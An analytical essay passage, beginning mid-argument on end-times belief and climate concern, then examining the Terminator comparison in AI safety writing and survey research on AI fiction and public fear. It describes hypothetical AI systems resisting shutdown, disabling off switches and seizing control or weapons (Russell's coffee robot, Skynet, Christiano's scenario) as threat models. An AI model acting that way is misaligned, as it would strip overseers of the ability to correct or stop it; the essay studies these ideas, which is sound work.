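Barker and Bearce's question about belief was too broad. They asked whether Jesus "will return to Earth someday", and 56% said yes. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* objected that this covers nearly every orthodox Christian since the fourth century, when the Second Coming entered the creed. The article is furious and in places unfair, but it is right about this. The calculation above applies only to people who think the end is near. When Pew Research Center asked almost the same question in 2022, 55% of Americans said that Jesus would return, but only 10% said he would definitely or probably do so in their lifetime. A believer who expects him in some unknown century should care about the climate in thirty years nearly as much as an atheist does.

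The climate question has problems too. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* draws on a researcher's 14 months of interviews with conservative Christians on the subject. Many of them distrusted the government and would have rejected any statement that called on it to act. In all nine focus groups, people thought scientists were predicting the end of the world, and they rejected that because the Bible says how the world will end. The word "catastrophic" alone could have put them off. The researcher did find the fatalism Barker and Bearce had in mind at a small Pentecostal church, where the pastor preached that the last days had come and one woman said that money spent on research was wasted. But most interviewees rejected this reasoning, pointing out that they still had bank accounts and were sending their children to college.

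Pew's survey came closer to measuring the relevant belief. *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment* (Alper 2022) reports that 39% of the 10,156 adults surveyed said "we are living in the end times". Of these, 51% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who said we are not. The figure was lowest, at 40%, among those who also thought the world would get worse until Jesus returned, a view close to the one in *Left Behind*. Two thirds of that group still thought climate change was at least somewhat serious.

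These gaps run in the direction that the fatalism argument predicts. They become much less impressive once the religious groups are separated:

| | Living in the end times | Climate change extremely or very serious |
|---|---|---|
| Historically Black Protestant | 76% | 68% |
| Evangelical Protestant | 63% | 34% |
| No religion | 23% | 70% |

Black Protestants are the group most likely to think that the end is near, yet they are about as worried about the climate as people with no religion. Politics explains concern about the climate better than end-times belief does. Among evangelicals, 78% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans called climate change extremely or very serious. Alper found a gap of 54 points between the parties, and only 5 points between evangelicals and people without a religion, with other factors held constant. The model didn't include end-times belief, so it isn't clear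 how much of the 11-point gap linked to that belief would remain if other factors were held constant.

Some people do reason in the way the critics fear. In a 2016 survey by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, 11% of Americans and 26% of evangelicals agreed that the end times are coming and therefore nobody needs to worry about global warming. The belief that God controls the climate may matter more, and people can hold it without expecting the end times. In Pew's survey, 29% of evangelicals gave it as a reason that climate change was not a serious problem. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, a post by researchers who tested whether this idea had a causal effect, reports that the message lowered concern.

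These surveys measured what people believe, and none recorded whether they had read *Left Behind*. Belief is a poor predictor of who did. Black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to say that we are living in the end times, yet Woods found Black readers among those least likely to enjoy the books.

The novels could have made people care less about a real danger only if they changed readers' beliefs and those beliefs then lowered readers' concern. A generous estimate would assume that the books turned five in every hundred readers into end-times believers, and that this belief caused the entire 11-point gap in Pew's survey. Even then, concern about climate change among readers would be only about half a point lower, too small a difference for a survey of ten thousand people to detect.

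## How AI safety writers have treated the Terminator comparison since 2000

For more than twenty years, people who work on AI safety have asked others not to compare their concerns with *The Terminator*. Most of them thought the comparison misled people or made a real danger sound silly. In 2022, a few writers argued that the comparison was fair and that denying it only confused people.

### Why a film is not evidence

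In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. He thought that such an end might be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat the robots, but that few people would enjoy watching it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at a small institute in California, quoted Bostrom in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people's first reply mentioned the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He didn't think they believed the films were real, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But they would cite the nuclear war that AI caused in *The Terminator* as if it had happened on another planet and might happen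 again here.

Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing about a fictional character as if he were real. Someone had cited the character, from a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, and Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware.

A fact is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a studio had a 90% chance of making a film like *The Terminator* whether or not the danger is real. Learning that the film exists should leave the estimate at 10%. If a real danger raised the chance of the film to 95%, perhaps because screenwriters had noticed good reasons for concern, the estimate should rise only to about 10.5%. The film should lower the estimate only if studios are more likely to make such films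 when AI is safe.

Amor Mundi's *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a critic's blog post, reported a reader's complaint that futurists such as Yudkowsky now dismissed all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't go quite that far, since it accepts that an author's choices can count as the author's opinion and be given the weight that opinion deserves. A story can also contain an argument, for example that a machine will resist being switched off, but being in a story makes the argument no better or worse.

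Yudkowsky also objected that stories cannot express uncertainty. He wrote a mock adventure in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A storyteller has to choose one weapon and one ending. People who start from a film also start from its questions, such as who would win the war, and may never ask whether there would be a war.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft chapter for a book published in 2008, explained the error as a mixture of availability and anchoring. Anchoring means that people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. In one experiment, people watched a wheel stop at 15 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25 for those who saw 15 and 45 for those who saw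 65. In another, asking whether Einstein first visited the United States before or after 1215 shifted people's guesses as much as asking about a plausible year.

If films work like this, knowing that *The Terminator* is absurd will not protect a viewer from its influence. But these experiments gave people a number to start from, which a film doesn't do. Yudkowsky assumed that a two-hour film must have a larger effect than a single number, and cited no experiment with a film.

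### Competence without malice

Other writers responded to the comparison by explaining what they were not afraid of. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, says that articles with pictures of armed robots combine up to three mistakes, about consciousness, evil and robots. A driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it has feelings. People don't hate ants, but they would flood an anthill to build a dam, and a very capable AI with the wrong goal might treat people with the same indifference. It would need only an internet connection, not a robot body, because it could make money and pay people to do physical work.

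Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, made a similar case in 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He called Hollywood's idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". He then described a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in the way. Nearly any goal would give it the same reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct. AI safety writers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different goals would have reason to use some of the same means.

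Russell thought designers could avoid the problem by making the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected result is 6 minus 8, or a loss of 2. If it leaves the off switch to a person who will press it only when the plan is harmful, the expected result is a gain of 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing from the switch. The method also relies on the person knowing when to press it.

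*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, argued that the danger comes from AI's indifference to people. Eden compared this to the way farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because anyone wants to enslave pigs. Eden also complained that critics often attacked film plots when they meant to attack the scientific claims, and that some even attributed those plots to researchers who had rejected them.

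When the Future of Life Institute published an even-handed open letter on AI safety, some news outlets gave it alarming headlines, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*. Russell told Fortson of *The Times* that he refused interviews unless the publication agreed not to use a picture of the Terminator. Fortson thought this slightly ironic, because in 2017 Russell had released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down students and members of Congress. Russell was not contradicting himself, because the film is about weapons that people build on purpose, but a casual viewer could easily have confused that danger with a machine uprising.

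### The case for saying yes

In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper, a reporter who covers AI risk, whether the threat was real. She replied that it didn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged serious work on the risk. In March 2022, the pseudonymous blogger skluug, who claimed no expertise, wrote in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* that the accurate answer was yes.

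skluug's case rests on two claims: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. These claims make a machine revolt a believable story, and they are also the reason researchers worry. This does not turn the film into evidence, but it does mean that the screenwriters and the researchers may have noticed the same possibility.

skluug also pointed out that in both films Skynet attacks to protect itself, not out of hatred. It behaves much like Russell's coffee robot would if somebody had given the robot nuclear missiles. Piper was not the only person to describe the film wrongly. The podcaster Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky in 2018, referred to the Terminator scenario as one of spontaneous malice, and Eden called Skynet malevolent. On this point the dialogue supports skluug, although a viewer who has watched machines herd people into camps could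 be forgiven for suspecting some ill feeling.

A Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator" described a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and explained this as meaning that they would be good at persuading people. Christiano replied that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence, and that this scenario really was more like *The Terminator*.

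skluug argued that denying the resemblance was "fundamentally dishonest" and bad tactics. If a speaker says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. skluug thought it better to admit that the idea sounds crazy and then defend it.

skluug also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. A comet hit Jupiter in 1994, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed in 1998, and American politicians of both parties supported a programme to find dangerous objects in space. But the comet was a real event, and it might have won that support without the films. Ord himself was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

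Yglesias took up the argument a few weeks later in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on Slow Boring. He had seen the first two films dozens of times and thought critics and defenders were talking about different parts of them. People who saw the films once, twenty years ago, remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, while Yglesias meant the nuclear war Skynet starts, which happens mostly offscreen. He also thought the third film was right to make Sarah Connor's success temporary, because armies that fear falling behind their rivals will keep developing systems like Skynet.

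### What the critics of that argument said

skluug collected the best replies in *followup on terminator*. A commenter called Mauricio wrote that engineers and policy staff are busy and already sceptical, and may stop listening to anything that sounds silly. They might also conclude that the speaker is worried only because of a film. skluug conceded that "fundamentally dishonest" had gone too far, since whether one thing is "like" another is a matter of judgement.

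Another reply was that "AI risk" covers much more than a machine revolt. Nobody would compare a biased hiring program to *The Terminator*, and even a catastrophe might come from governments using AI for mass surveillance. skluug agreed and said the post should have made clear that it was only about the threat to human survival from AI with the wrong goals.

skluug thought the biggest hole in the post was its silence about killer robots. Commenters objected that the film teaches people to look for danger in androids, and that it spends hours on fights which humans win, when a war with a far more intelligent system would probably be over at once. This matters for policy. Someone who expects metal soldiers might ask for a ban on armed robots and see no reason to regulate a program in a data centre.

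Aryeh Englander, who had often explained AI risk to newcomers, reported that the Terminator comparison rarely made the risk seem less plausible to them. He said most people easily separated the time travel from the main concern, and the film made the danger feel more real. Mauricio and Englander could both be right, because Englander spoke to people who stayed for the explanation, while the people Mauricio had in mind might have left before it. Another commenter suggested testing different messages on the public.

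### Skynet and the technical argument compared

The films and the researchers' argument agree on some features and not on others:

| Feature | In the first two films | In the technical argument | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off (second film) | Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on | Yes, but sceptics reject the argument |
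| Speed | Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after going online | Some expect a sudden leap, others steady progress | Disputed |
| Control of weapons | The military puts Skynet in charge of its missiles | One route to power, but an internet connection might be enough | Partly |
| Hatred | Skynet sees people as a threat | Indifference is enough | Yes, neither needs it |
| Awakening | Skynet attacks after becoming self-aware | Consciousness makes no difference | No |
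| Humanoid robots | Terminators hunt the survivors | The system needs no body | No |
| A winnable war | The humans have won by 2029 | People would probably lose to a far more capable system | No |

The films are fairly close to the argument for AI risk in why a machine might attack people, but mostly wrong about how it would do so. Because fighting fills most of the running time, skluug and the commenters are both partly right.

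Researchers disagree about how suddenly AI will advance. skluug considered Skynet a fairly faithful picture of the sudden leap that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described. Russell told Fortson that progress would come through a steady series of advances, and that nobody would wake up one day to find HAL 9000 running the world.

Skynet's awakening is harder to classify than it appears in the table. "Self-aware" might only mean that Skynet understands it is a computer that its operators can switch off. A system would need to know this to resist being switched off, and could know it without feeling anything. But the film gives the exact minute, 2:14 in the morning, as though a mind had just woken up. A viewer who takes that literally might wait for a similar moment, which may never come, before starting to worry about real AI.

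As for the war, skluug thought that if superintelligence is possible, the accurate description of the danger is "worse than Terminator".

### How much depends on the film being wrong

Suppose, using invented figures, that the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 3%, divided among four routes, at most one of which can happen. A Skynet-like attack accounts for 0.5 percentage points, a system that quietly pursues the wrong goal for 1.0, people who use AI to make a pathogen for 0.8, and a gradual handover of control for 0.7. Proving that a Skynet-like attack is impossible would still leave a risk of 2.5%.

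How much a refutation of the Terminator scenario lowers the estimated risk from AI depends on the reason behind it. Pointing out that time machines don't exist doesn't lower the risk, because Skynet could start a nuclear war without one. A proof that machines will always let people switch them off would rule out the Skynet route and perhaps all of the wrong-goal route, leaving a risk of 1.5%. It wouldn't reduce the risk of people using AI to make a pathogen, since they wouldn't want to switch the system off.

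People can also make the opposite mistake and judge a detailed story more likely than the general claim that covers it. Yudkowsky describes several experiments by Tversky and Kahneman on this error, the conjunction fallacy. In the best known, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

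The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk by Yudkowsky, called his account of the conjunction fallacy ridiculous because plausible does not mean probable. That objection is reasonable for the Linda problem, since the students may have been judging which description suited her. It is less convincing for another experiment, in which 125 students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones and would win $25 if their chosen sequence came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% bet on the longer one, apparently because it looked more like the rolls of a mostly green die.

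In a study of business students about to travel to Bangkok, one group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home alone, while another would pay only $7.44 for insurance covering the entire trip. People might judge AI risk in the same way, with one group giving a Skynet-like attack a 5% chance and another giving any AI catastrophe 3%. Those answers can't both be right, because a Skynet-like attack is itself an AI catastrophe. Detailed scenarios written to persuade, including those that AI safety writers published in 2025, can lead readers into this error as easily as a film can.

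### "Terminator" as a dismissal

People who think the danger is imaginary use the film too. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists "Terminator-like fantasies" among the phrases that critics have applied to AI safety work, alongside "technopanic" and "AI weenies". Yampolskiy opposes these critics. He compares some of them to climate change deniers and suspects that AI researchers' salaries affect their judgement, so his survey is a better guide to which objections exist than to how good they are. Several of the objections deserve an answer.

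One objection is that the AI of the time could do only narrow tasks. Yglesias quotes Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, who told the BBC that uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". The BBC's article contrasted Skynet with programs that played board games or recognised faces. Prospect wrote that the AI of its day was not obviously a forerunner of Skynet. This was a fair description of most systems then, but the objection is much weaker now that a single system can write software, discuss medicine and operate a computer.

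A second objection is that a machine will not want to survive or gain power unless somebody programs it to. The usual answer is Russell's coffee robot, but that robot plans ahead and pursues a single goal without limit. A system that answers a question and then stops might have no such motive. Even Eden, who took the danger seriously, noted that the best-known argument for a drive to survive assumes an AI that improves itself and tries to maximise some measure of success. How closely real systems fit that description is an engineering question, and films are not evidence about it.

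Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that every doomsday scenario needs a long series of steps and fails if any one step fails. He is right about any single scenario. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance, all seven happen only 48% of the time, and Yudkowsky agrees that people tend to overestimate the probability of such chains. But Shermer's objection is weaker against the total risk, because a catastrophe needs only one route to succeed. Seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance that at least one happens. Neither calculation means much until sceptics and worriers agree on how many separate routes exist and how many steps those routes share.

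Other critics think the film directs attention to the wrong culprit. Vice's *Terminator got the AI takeover wrong but that doesn't make me feel better* argued that the motives of the people behind the algorithms are a more pressing worry than the motives of the algorithms themselves. The two worries are compatible, but a government with a limited budget may have to choose which to address.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in 2005 that the American government guarded against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that would help in any disaster. Schneier (2023) took a similarly cautious approach to AI in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He thought catastrophic risks from AI and robots deserved concern because such systems act directly on the physical world, but he expected warning of new dangers. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that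 truly dangerous machines would come long after less intelligent and less belligerent ones, which would themselves follow machines that were merely grumpy or annoying.

This is probably the best reason for calm, because small accidents would give people time to learn. It assumes that early machines will fail in ways that reveal what later ones might do, and that companies and governments will respond. Russell also expects gradual progress, but he concludes that safety work should start now, since it may take decades and nobody knows how much time is left.

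## Surveys and experiments on AI fiction and fear of AI since 2015

People who argued about the Terminator comparison mostly relied on their own conversations. Since 2015, researchers have asked thousands of people where they learn about AI and what they fear from it. In a few experiments, they showed some people a robot story, a picture of Skynet or an alarming headline, and compared their answers with those of people who saw something else.

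Most of this research dates from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so its figures for how many people were worried or hopeful about AI are out of date. A link between watching films and worrying about AI might last longer, but it could also have weakened now that people can judge AI by using it.

### What people thought of when they heard "AI"

Before ChatGPT, many more people had learned about AI from films than from using it knowingly. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, which a Google team ran with the polling company Ipsos in July 2019. Asked where they had learned about AI, 45% chose social media, 42% television reports and 40% films or television shows. Only 13% mentioned their own experience with products that use AI.

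Some people in the survey cited films as if they were evidence. One American wondered whether anyone else watched science fiction, because "it ALWAYS ends badly". But these comments don't show how common such reasoning was. About a third of Canadians expressed some worry when asked how AI made them feel, compared with 9% of Indians, but the paper does not report whether Canadians had seen more films about AI. The team counted a mention of Skynet or the Terminator as "futuristic" rather than "worrying", unless the person added something negative.

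People can learn about AI from films without a film being the first thing they think of when AI comes up. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what came to mind first when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet. Another 56 mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. By far the most common answer was robots, which 554 people gave.

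*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from the spring of 2020 in which 1,222 Americans chose from a list of images of AI. They could choose more than one, and 647 chose helpful robots while 527 chose killer robots. Killer robots were therefore familiar to many people who might not have mentioned them unprompted. This matters because people tend to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. If few people think of Skynet until reminded, *The Terminator* may affect their judgement mainly when a news article prints a picture from the film.

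Of the people who rated the Terminator series, 35% called its portrayal of AI realistic and 49% called it unrealistic. The team also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the film. This participant thought a machine that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another might accidentally destroy everyone while optimising some product, which is close to what AI safety writers had been saying.

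In *"Scary Robots"*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain how they felt about four hopes for AI and four matching fears, which Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and nonfiction. Only two of the eight, the hopes that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of the sample thought AI meant robots.

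That survey measured people's reactions to ideas that are common in fiction, but it can't show that fiction caused those reactions. Someone who has never seen a film about AI could still dislike the thought of machines turning on their makers.

### Whether people who watch more science fiction are more afraid

*Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Liang and Lee, 2017) analysed a national survey of about 1,500 American adults. Roughly a quarter had a heightened fear of robots and AI, and people exposed to more science fiction tended to be more afraid. The analysis controlled for age, sex, education and income, but because it used a single survey, it can't rule out that people who were already more afraid sought out more science fiction.

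In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who remembered more robots were less anxious about real ones. People who recalled humanlike robots, or robots they felt sorry for, also had more favourable attitudes towards robots.

Cultivation theory could fit both results, because it predicts that viewers absorb whatever the stories usually show. Someone who remembers R2-D2 and WALL-E has absorbed a different picture of robots from someone who remembers only the Terminator. But liking robots may also lead people to remember more of them. The older adults were thinking about a machine that might help around the house, so their answers are little evidence of whether they expected an AI system to seize control of a country.

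Nader and colleagues came closer to answering that question. They asked people what AI can do and let them tick as many answers as they liked. About 19% ticked "take over the world" and 51% ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to tick the takeover answer. They were more likely to tick job losses and surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

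The team then compared people who thought entertainment media show AI realistically with people who thought they do not:

| | Media show AI realistically | Media do not |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about AI's future, among those with a view | 83% | 64% |

The gap on takeover is small: 108 of 455 people in one group and 33 of 175 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five. Nader and colleagues report a much stronger result, with a p-value of 0.005. Their test may have included people who were undecided about realism, whom these counts leave out.

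The people who found the films realistic were also considerably more optimistic, so finding films about AI realistic didn't necessarily mean fearing it. Some of them may have been thinking of *Her*, in which AI doesn't destroy civilisation, and which more than half of those who rated it called realistic. The takeover question is also ambiguous, since a person could tick it because they thought AI might one day be able to take over, even if they thought a takeover very unlikely.

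Surveying the same people twice gives better evidence than surveying them once. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 members of their sample again in the autumn of 2020. Both times they asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it and banning it altogether, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4. How often people watched science fiction did not predict their scores in March, how those scores changed over the next six months, or whether they thought of disaster when they first heard the term "AI".

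Following technology news did predict a change. People who followed it nearly every day ended up scoring about 0.3 points higher than otherwise similar people who rarely did. In those months, 55% of news coverage presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control.

Watching science fiction seems to have mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day but rarely discussed technology, support for AI rose by about 0.2 points with each step on a four-step scale of science fiction viewing. Among people who discussed technology nearly every day but rarely followed the news, it fell by about 0.25 points per step. These are extreme cases calculated from the study's model, and few people would fit either description. Adding the combinations improved the model's predictions by less than one percentage point.

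One explanation is that viewers use news or conversation to decide which films to take seriously. Someone who reads about AI diagnosing diseases may think of Data, the helpful android in *Star Trek*, while friends talking about AI may prefer to joke about Skynet. This is a guess, because Brewer and colleagues did not record what people discussed.

The survey is good evidence against the idea that science fiction in general was steadily turning Americans against AI in 2020. It is weaker evidence about any one film, because the viewing question grouped *Star Trek* with *The Terminator*. Most of the sample had also presumably first seen a hostile robot in fiction decades earlier, so a six-month window may have come too late to detect the effect.

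### Stories that made robots less unsettling

Most of the experiments that used whole stories featured friendly robots. *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) describes an experiment at a technology museum in Austria with Telenoid, a puppet-sized robot that transmits a human operator's voice, expressions and gestures. Such robots often make people uneasy because they look almost but not quite human, an effect known as the uncanny valley.

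Researchers randomly assigned visitors to read a short story with the robot Telenoid as its main character, a factual leaflet about the robot, or nothing before meeting it. The robot's operator didn't know what anyone had read. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie, more humanlike and more appealing than the others did, according to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), a post on a blog about the psychology of fiction.

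The leaflet did not have the same effect, so the story seems to have done more than supply information. The experiment was small, with about 25 people in each group (75 participants in total according to the abstract, 72 according to OnFiction). Telenoid also has no intelligence of its own, because a person operates it, so a visitor could find it charming and still think that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

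In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films. *Robot & Frank* (2012) is about an ageing jewel thief with dementia and the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), which has no robots, is about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

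Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what care robots could do, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large when they answered again about two weeks later. But they were not clearly more willing to use such a robot. The gap was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 points later, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size with so few people.

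Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect of the films. Students with a clearer idea of care robots found it easier to accept them as part of their own lives, and those who accepted them were more willing to use one. The researchers assigned the films at random, but not the students' clarity or acceptance, so a general liking for gadgets could explain why clarity, acceptance and willingness were related. The more reliable finding is that the films gave students a clearer idea of care robots but did not clearly change their willingness to use one.

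The team warns that a film in which technology punishes human arrogance might have made people less accepting. If *The Terminator* worked like *Robot & Frank* in reverse, viewers would picture a machine revolt much more clearly but change their views about what to do only slightly.

Appel and colleagues also describe an experiment by David Rapp and others (2014) that tested whether people keep fantasy separate from what they know about the world. Participants read the same information in either an ordinary story or a fantasy story, then answered questions about the real world. They used information from both kinds of story, but less often from the fantasy stories.

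Rapp's experiment gives some support to the idea that viewers see Skynet as fantasy, like vampires. Green and Brock could not test this because their stories were realistic. But Rapp's readers still took information from the fantastic stories, so they separated fantasy from reality only partly, and the experiment didn't show that a fantasy makes a real warning less believable.

Some people describe reacting this way. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, one member of a focus group about AI in medicine had first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and said the films made it seem like "a fantasy world". This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show whether they later dismissed warnings about AI.

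### Menacing images and alarming headlines

Some of Brewer's collaborators had earlier tested menacing images of AI in a 2021 experiment. According to Brewer and colleagues, participants saw pictures of AI together with a short text. Some pictures showed threatening machines from films, including Skynet and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film, and others showed helpful robots. The text presented AI either as a means of progress or as a danger that people might not be able to control.

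Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing picture with the text about danger, and highest among those who saw a helpful robot with the text about progress. A picture of Skynet thus seems to have had more influence when the text beside it gave people a reason to take it seriously. In this experiment a frightening picture and a frightening text reinforced each other, whereas people who complain about newspapers illustrating articles on AI safety with a metal skull usually say that the picture makes the article look silly.

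However, someone who sees Skynet beside a warning might oppose AI because it now seems creepy, without believing it will cause a catastrophe. An image of Skynet in a survey also lacks almost everything that makes a film absorbing.

In another experiment, for a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev found that describing AI as progress or as a danger changed almost none of people's opinions. The one clear result was that a message combining both descriptions made people feel more positive. Many participants described, in their own words, threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment, which suggests that they had those images in mind before the experiment.

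Critics of AI safety often say that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions. Several experts made this claim in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. One said that scenarios of superhuman AI are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi published their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of present harms or a benefit. Those who read about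 catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms. All groups worried more about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

The experiment tested news headlines, not fiction. Unlike a film, a headline about human extinction presents the danger as something that serious people believe in. So although the result counts against the claim that warnings about extinction use up people's limited capacity for worry, it can't show whether *The Terminator* increases concern or makes the danger seem laughable.

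It also does not rule out the narrower kind of distraction that Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests. Someone with Skynet in mind might still worry about biased hiring but never think of a catastrophe in which a small group uses AI to make a pathogen. To test that, researchers would have to ask about several routes to catastrophe separately.

### What a direct test of a film would need

None of these experiments showed people a film about an AI uprising and then asked how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. This is the main gap in the evidence. The closest studies used a film about a friendly robot, still pictures of hostile machines, or headlines.

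*The Terminator* would be a poor choice for such an experiment. Appel and colleagues excluded six students who had already seen or heard of one of the films they used. Applying that rule to *The Terminator* would leave almost nobody to test. Researchers could use an obscure film about a machine revolt instead, but they would be measuring the effect of a first encounter with the story, which most adults had long ago.

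The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose the film raises the share of people who think AI can take over the world from 19% to 24%, the same gap that Nader and colleagues found between people who trusted films about AI and those who did not. Researchers would need about 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. They would almost certainly miss it with 56 students, the number in the care-robot experiment.

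They would also need to question each person before and after the film, because an average could hide that some viewers were frightened and others laughed.

### "Killer robots" and public opinion on weapons

Researchers have tested the Terminator's influence on the debate over whether to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. A group of organisations called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began campaigning for a ban in 2013. Opponents of a ban accused the group of using science fiction to frighten the public.

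In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), the political scientist Carpenter doubted that films had caused the public's concern. Carpenter pointed out that American films and television portray armed robots in many different ways, and thought it more likely that uprising stories had become politically prominent because people were already uneasy about machines that kill. In an early survey, Carpenter found that calling such machines "killer robots" did not change people's opinion of a ban.

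In early surveys, opposition to killer robots was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military, and was strongest at both political extremes, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. These results also fit badly with the idea that opponents were confusing the weapons with a film, since soldiers have better sources of information about weapons than films.

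Young and Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans. They asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, some of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. They also varied whether the questions used the term "killer robots".

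The two report in their summary for Good Authority, a political science site, that neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People opposed the weapons about as much whether or not the survey had just reminded them of science fiction, and whichever name it used for the weapons.

Devoted fans, however, responded differently. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the difference was larger if they first received a reminder of the films. Selection could explain why fans were more opposed in general, because people who watch many robot films may have thought harder about robots. It can't easily explain the effect of the reminder, which was assigned at random.

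That would fit the theory of availability, as only people who remember many robot films can be reminded of many. However, Young and Carpenter looked for several effects and found this one only in a small part of the sample. If a tenth of the participants were devoted fans, each half would have included about 50 of them, and a percentage based on 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

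When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They wrote about morality, principles and military tactics. Young and Carpenter concluded that the public's opposition was mostly a response to the weapons themselves. The explanations are not conclusive on their own, because people don't always know where their opinions come from, but they are consistent with the experiment's results.

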